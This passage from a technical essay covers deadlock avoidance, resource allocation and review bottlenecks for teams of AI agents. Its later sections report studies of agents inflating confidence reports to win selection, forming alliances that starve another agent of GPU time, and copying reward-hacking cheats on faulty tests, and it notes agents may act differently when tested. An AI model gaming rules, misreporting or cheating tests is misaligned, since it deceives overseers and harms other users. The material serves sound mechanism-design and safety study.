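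Splitting one lock into several also helps. Ten locks that agents need equally often raise the limit from 2.5 to 25 agents. But if half of all jobs need the main branch R, R alone limits the team to 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 agents, however finely the designer divides the rest of the project.

Database designers have long had to choose between coarse locks, which cover a lot of data, and fine ones. *A Performance Study of Locking Granularity in Shared-Nothing Parallel Database Systems* (Dandamudi, Au and Chow, 1997) explains that fine locks let more work proceed at the same time but take more effort to manage. *Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (Gray, Lorie and colleagues, 1976) shows how to use both at once. With this method, an agent that changes three files locks only those files and marks the repository to show that it holds locks inside it. Other agents can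 do the same with other files. An agent that wants to rename a function in a thousand files can lock the whole repository with one request, but must wait until the other agents' marks are gone.

Fine-grained locks can also bring deadlock back. Agents that lock a repository's files one at a time can end up waiting in a circle, each for a file that the next one holds. A single lock on the whole repository prevents this.

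When resources are spread over several sites, the sites may have to exchange messages before granting a request. Sánchez, Sipma and Manna (2007), in *Generating Efficient Distributed Deadlock Avoidance Controllers*, report that designers consider a general method of this kind impractical because the communication overhead outweighs its advantage over simple deadlock prevention.

### Agents that join, leave or start others

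A supervisor computed for A and B does not cover a third agent. When agent C arrives, someone has to model it and compute a new supervisor. If C can be in ten states, there are up to ten times as many joint states to search. Until the new supervisor is ready, C must wait or work without the guarantee.

The banker's algorithm can admit a new agent at any time. If the current state is safe, the new agent holds nothing, and its maximum does not exceed the total, then the new state is also safe, because the other agents can all finish first and return everything they hold.

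Sub-agents are harder to coordinate because a parent often waits for its sub-agent's result. Suppose there are four GPUs, and an agent that has declared a maximum of two holds both. It starts a sub-agent that needs three and waits for it. The banker's algorithm finds an order in which both can finish, with the parent first because it needs no more GPUs. But the parent cannot finish before the sub-agent, which can get only two GPUs, so both wait forever. Acquiring locks in a fixed order does not prevent this kind of deadlock either. If agent A holds the lock on resource R and waits for a sub-agent that needs R, they deadlock over a single lock. The parent must either release what the sub-agent needs or pass it on.

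Other proofs, including those for Dijkstra's semaphore, the fixed order of locks, and the free spaces of Bozga and Sifakis, hold for any number of agents because they make no assumption about how many there are. A fixed order must also have a place for each new resource. Sorting files by their full path names provides one without a central list, as long as each file has only one name.

The drinking philosophers can admit a newcomer if all its neighbours have precedence over it. The newcomer is then in the same position as a philosopher who has just eaten, so it cannot create a circle of precedence. It can bring the forks it will share with its neighbours if all those forks are dirty. When a philosopher leaves, its neighbours have to be told, or they may wait forever for its forks.

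Sánchez and colleagues describe a method for agents that need helpers on other machines. In their example, machines r and s have two slots each. Some agents start on r and need a helper on s to finish, and others start on s and need a helper on r. Two agents of each kind fill all four slots, so no helper can start.

A reserve on s prevents this. Machine s starts a new agent only if both its slots are free, but it starts a helper whenever one slot is free. So at most one slot on s can hold an agent waiting for a helper. The other slot is free or holds a helper, which needs nothing further and can finish. The agents on r can therefore get their helpers and finish, which frees slots on r for the helpers of agents on s.

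Each machine needs only its own count of free slots, and the proof covers any number of agents, including those created while the system is running. But the designer must know in advance which helpers each kind of agent may call, and the calls must not form a loop, so the proof does not cover an agent that can start copies of itself to any depth. A simple program can calculate the reserves, but if the numbers of slots are fixed in advance, deciding whether suitable reserves exist is NP-complete. If the reserves are badly chosen, adding slots can make a deadlock possible where there was none before.

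*Model-checking parametric lock-sharing systems against regular constraints* (Mascle, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2023) studies processes that can start other processes and create new locks for them. Checking such a system is undecidable in general, even if each process uses at most four locks. The proof uses an ever-growing chain of processes that can simulate any computer, where each process stores one symbol and communicates with its neighbours through locks.

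With nested locks, the problem is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. It becomes polynomial if the number of locks per process and the complexity of the property have fixed limits. The method analyses the finitely many types of process, so it works however many processes the system starts. In one example, a process starts any number of philosophers before closing the ring. A single check can show for rings of every size that if one philosopher keeps eating, they all do. However, the model has no instruction for waiting until a sub-process has finished, and this kind of waiting caused the deadlock over the GPUs.

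### Ways round the limits

A **fixed order** requires no search and works for any number of agents, but it may make agents hold resources longer than they need to. Suppose a team has twenty test databases. A typical job takes 40 minutes and includes a 30-minute trial in one database, followed by a two-minute merge into R. If agents take R only for the merge, s is 0.05 and R can serve twenty agents. If the order puts R before the databases, each agent holds R for 32 minutes, so s is 0.8 and R can serve only 1.25 agents. It is therefore best to put the most contested resource last, even if agents such as A must reserve a database a few minutes early.

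Local rules, such as reserved slots, avoid both the joint states and the central program. But they leave some capacity idle, because s may have to turn away a new agent even when one of its slots is free and no helper needs it. They also work only for the kinds of request the designer has listed.

Dividing the grid into regions keeps each computation small. A grid of 30 by 30 cells contains 100 blocks of 3 by 3, and blocks with the same layout can use the same shield. Robots lose some freedom at the borders, and a shield that prevents collisions inside each block does not guarantee that robots can move between blocks. If four full blocks form a ring, the robots in each can be stuck waiting for space in the next, so the designer also has to limit the number of robots in such rings.

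**Abstraction** merges states that the rule does not need to distinguish. If it matters only whether an agent is waiting for R, holding it or doing something else, each agent's ten states become three, and twenty agents have about 3.5 billion joint states instead of 10²⁰. If the agents are also interchangeable, the model only needs to count how many are in each state, which leaves 231 combinations. Bansal and colleagues expect the largest gains in scale to come from new methods that use symmetry, modularity and abstraction. But a simplified model can make a supervisor too cautious. If the model does not distinguish an agent that still needs D from one that has finished with it, the supervisor must assume that both need D, so it will refuse some safe requests.

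## What the guarantees require of agents that cannot be verified

A supervisor that assumes worst-case behavior from every agent guarantees safety, but it cannot make any agent finish. Mutual exclusion likewise holds for any agent policy, even a hostile one, provided that every access goes through the enforcement layer. Other guarantees hold only if the agents cooperate, for example by releasing the resources they hold or stating their needs truthfully.

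| Property | Assumption | What happens if it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one agent uses R | Every access goes through the enforcement layer | Two agents write to R at once | Keep passwords away from agents; have R check fencing tokens |
| No circular wait under a fixed order | A program rejects requests out of order, and agents wait only for numbered resources | Agents wait in a circle that includes a message or a sub-agent | Deadlines for such waits |
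| No deadlock under the banker's algorithm | Agents state their maximum need correctly and return what they borrow | An agent that stated too little gets stuck; one that stated too much holds up others | Caps on stated needs; expiry |
| Every waiting agent gets a turn | Holders release the resource | The others wait forever | Leases with fencing tokens |
| The most urgent agent goes first | Agents state their urgency truthfully | The agent that exaggerates most goes first | Priorities based on observable facts; quotas; payments |
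| Agents finish under a nonblocking supervisor | After a refusal, an agent tries something else | The agent gives up or repeats the refused request | A limit on retries; another agent or a person takes over |
| The result matches the launch order under MTPO | Agents judge correctly which changes affect their work | Work based on old data remains | Programs that recheck stated conditions |
| Vehicles do not collide within their free spaces | Each vehicle can stop within its calculated braking distance | A vehicle leaves its free space | Larger safety margins; lower speeds |

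Each remedy depends on an assumption. With a lease, the holder no longer has to release D, but D must be usable whenever the lease expires, and it may not be if a change to D's tables is only half finished. A limit on retries helps only if someone else can do the task. There is also little solid evidence on how enforcement affects agents' work. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

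Even a guarantee that holds for any policy holds only within the designer's model, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which the outcome of an action is partly random.) The paper also proves that, even when the model is perfect, no shield can in general both enforce a limit such as "at most one run in a thousand may end in a collision" and never interfere with a policy that respects it. Designers would like such a shield because a classical one blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability, and this may leave an agent with almost nothing to do.

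The proof uses a small example, which one can picture as a robot that enters one of two corridors at random, with equal odds. Each corridor has a safe detour and a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the limit on collisions is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors respects the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always collides. Unless it can read the policy, a shield that finds the robot in the left corridor cannot tell what the policy would have done in the right one. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it lets through the policy that always collides, and if it forbids either one, it interferes with a policy that respects the limit.

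### Resources missing from the model

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven coding agents that shared one access key for Anthropic's models and one network proxy. Nobody had planned how the agents would share them. *HiveMind* (2026) reports that three agents failed with connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The researchers believe all eleven would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

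HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. It limits simultaneous requests, counts the requests made in the last minute, slows down when errors occur and retries failed requests for the agents. In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without it and at most 18% failed with it. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, so programs that retry by themselves would probably fail less often without HiveMind than these agents did. Retrying failed requests helped most. When HiveMind only limited simultaneous requests, 82% of agents still failed, because that doesn't control how many requests are made over a period of time, which is what a rate limit restricts.

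Such failures can occur even when average capacity is sufficient, if the agents all make their requests at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examined language-model agents competing for a limited resource. It suggests that the agents read patterns into the last five to ten rounds and, because they reason alike, respond with bursts of demand at the same time.

An unlisted resource can also undermine a lock that works correctly. HiveMind gives each agent a token budget and stops the agent when it runs out. If A holds D at that moment and nothing releases the lock, B waits for an agent that is no longer running. A deadlock detector would not catch this because there is no circular wait.

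Reviewers' time is harder to include because no program controls it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their merged pull requests using AI. After ten months, they had nearly reached the target. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. However, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, so the study does not show that quality suffered.

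The evidence from public projects is less consistent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. Agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

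For digital services, the best safeguard is to refuse by default. An agent in a sandbox can reach only the services that the designer has listed, so a forgotten service is unavailable and someone notices. The designer can also limit the queue of changes awaiting review. If twenty agents each finish three changes a day and two people can each review ten, the queue grows by 40 changes a day, even if every lock works. If each agent may have only one change awaiting review, the queue never exceeds 20 and the agents slow down to the reviewers' pace. Reviewers can also sort the queue by expected effort. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that predicts effort from simple features such as file types and the size of the change. The 20% of pull requests that it selected included 69% of those that would take the most effort.

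### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Agents can follow every rule about access and still produce work that does not fit together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price it has read, and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. The two changes merge without a conflict. But if someone reads a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the service still returns 100.

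The STALE benchmark counts a failure as a conflict only if the test passes with each change alone and fails with both together. The researchers first took 417 pairs of pull requests already merged into the web framework Django and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair independently. Only one of 834 runs produced a conflict. An earlier count was too high, partly because the researchers had run only one task's tests on each separate change but both tasks' tests on the combination. A change that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like a conflict.

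Xia, Wu and Park then built tasks around 12 real Django functions. While an agent wrote code that used a function, a script renamed the function, added a required input or changed what it returned. This caused a conflict in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the completed change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

Neither rate shows how often such conflicts occur in practice. The merged pull requests had already been through review, and the researchers had excluded pairs with textual conflicts. The constructed tasks forced the agent to use the function that was changing. Measuring the true rate would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

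Mediratta and colleagues tested two parallel Claude agents on contradictory tasks, where a conflict is certain. Giving each agent the tests for its own request raised the success rate only from 16% to 38%, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. In 58% of the failures on these tasks, each agent's code worked alone but the two could not be combined into working code. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of those cases, so someone would have noticed. Failures on complementary tasks were harder to notice, because in 53% of them the code merged cleanly but the two halves disagreed on something like a name or the data format.

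A serializable result can still be wrong. Taking turns satisfies mutual exclusion and is serializable by definition, but on contradictory tasks the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's work in 23% of handovers. After an overwrite, the first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when its work survived. Showing the second agent the history of edits raised the share of overwrites across all tasks from 15% to 30%. With the history, agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

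The best safeguard is to test changes in combination. The enforcement layer can check changes to R one at a time and accept each only if the tests for all earlier tasks still pass. It then refuses a change that causes a hidden conflict, but only if a test covers that conflict. In the price example, a test would have to read a price, use the new function and read the price again. The agent that wrote the function did not know that copies existed, so it had no particular reason to write that test.

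Agents can also settle who owns the disputed code. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent both requests and let the agents exchange messages, pairs that named an owner succeeded in 61% of contradictory tasks, compared with 29% for pairs that did not. Part of the difference may be because ownership is easier to settle in easier tasks.

### Agents with different owners

Suppose A and B belong to different companies that share a computing cluster, and the scheduler runs the job with the highest declared urgency first. Declaring a higher urgency carries no penalty and can only move a job forward, so each owner has a reason to exaggerate. Once every job is declared to have the highest urgency, the scheduler cannot use the declarations to tell which jobs are more urgent. *Pod Priority and Preemption*, a page in the official documentation of the cluster system Kubernetes, warns that a malicious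 user could start programs at the highest priority and so push out other people's. It suggests a quota on the use of high priorities.

Language models exploit such rules without being malicious. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents report their confidence in their contributions, and only the two with the highest reports were selected. Once selection brought a reward, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 95.8% of eligible agents moved above the cutoff. Whether misreporting helps an agent depends on the rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misstated their preferences often got a better match under one allocation rule but seldom under another.

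A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting. Write u(r, v) for an agent's gain if it reports r and its true value is v. The condition is

u(v, v) ≥ u(r, v)

for all r and v, whatever the other agents report. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a standard way to achieve this. A higher report must never cost an agent its place, and a successful agent pays the lowest report that would still have won.

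For example, a GPU slot might be worth 10 credits to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If all three report truthfully, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. A would still pay 7 if it reported 20, and would lose the slot if it reported 6. If B reported 11 instead of 7, it would win but pay 10 for a slot worth 7 to it.

This works for values that only the agent needs to know. Confidence is different because the system relies on the report being accurate. An obvious idea is to penalise inaccurate reports, and in Zhou and colleagues' test this reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still moved above the cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while a place is worth the same however narrowly the agent wins it. If an exaggeration of size d costs ηd² and a place is worth b, exaggerating pays whenever d is enough to win the place and

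b > ηd².

With η = 1 and b = 0.05, an agent can profitably exaggerate by up to 0.22.

Zhou and colleagues therefore cancel the reward for selection, charge each agent for the loss its selection causes the others, and pay for accuracy and useful contributions, as determined by random audits of the outcomes. With this scheme, 0.8% of eligible agents moved above the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the penalty alone in the same test. The agents had a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, so they did not have to work out which was best. The proof also assumes that the designer knows everything an agent gains from selection and that the agent maximises its expected payoff in the current round. Agents need not be honest for the scheme to work, but they must pursue the payoff the designer has specified.

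Agents can also shut others out without making false statements. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents identical jobs on one GPU, each with a six-hour and a four-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a price the agents could afford. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, sometimes explaining that it was "creating an ally". When the third did the same for the first, the two used all 20 hours and the second could not finish. When each use carried an $80 fee, the alliance was only temporary. Huang and colleagues add that warnings against such behaviour are often ineffective if the rules still reward it.

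An equal quota would have prevented the alliance, but it would have given each agent only six hours and 40 minutes, too little for both stages. In strict queue order, too, all three agents would have finished the first stage without enough time left for the second. Quotas guarantee access but can waste capacity when jobs come in large pieces. They also have to apply to owners, since an owner could otherwise get a larger share by starting more agents.

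When the queue is long, an agent that releases a GPU may wait hours for another, so its owner reasonably prefers to hold on to an idle GPU. Charging agents for the time they hold a resource, whether or not they use it, removes much of the advantage of hoarding. Credits can make quotas more flexible by letting owners lend unused capacity and recover it later. *Credit Fairness* (2026) proves that, under one such rule, overstating demand does not increase an agent's benefit in the current round. According to *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), agents gain most from exaggerating when resources are moderately scarce. When resources are plentiful, agents get what they need anyway, and when they are very scarce, the rule limits even agents that ask for a lot.

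### Breaches that spread

If agents break rules independently, occasional breaches are often tolerable. Suppose each of five philosophers breaks the seating rule in 1% of rounds. A deadlock requires at least two to break it in the same round, which happens in about 0.1% of rounds. If the others copy whoever breaks it first, that happens in almost 5% of rounds.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy one another's breaches, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report impossible tasks. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Team members could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a note of whether the system had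 accepted it. The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, were as follows:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An audit has reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after an earlier accepted cheat | 70% |
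| New problem and empty record, after an earlier empty record | 32% |

The value in the last row is high, probably because the team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison where no agent had seen a cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

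Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

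The experiments used programming tests that the agents had no honest way to pass. An agent that needs a lock can usually wait for it, and nobody has established that agents in that position would copy a teammate that skips the lock. But a shared log that shows unlocked writes succeeding would give them the same kind of example.

The best protection is to refuse a breach before it succeeds, so that the shared record never contains an accepted one. Warnings also work better before the system accepts a cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did so despite the same warning. Perhaps refused attempts should also be removed from the shared record, since many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid recommends testing this.

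### Testing the policy instead

Operators could also test the agents and accept them if they fail rarely enough. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%.

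As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes n test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. In the earlier example with twenty agents, a rate of 0.1% still meant one breach a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

The limit also applies only while conditions stay the same. In one of Vaid's experiments, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven with an empty record, which puts the rate below about 2%. With the same model and rule, 14% cheated when the record contained six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. A new version of the model would need new tests, and no number of runs helps if an agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

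Testing whole teams comes closer to real use but provides fewer independent runs. Because the agents influence each other, a test of a 256-agent network is closer to one independent run than to 256.

Testing is most useful for behaviour that no enforcement layer can compel, such as judging correctly whether a notice matters under *CoAgent*'s protocol. Tests can also help set the limits that a layer enforces. If an agent releases D within 40 minutes in 99% of test runs, a 40-minute lease without renewal will interrupt about one run in a hundred, as long as real tasks resemble the test tasks.
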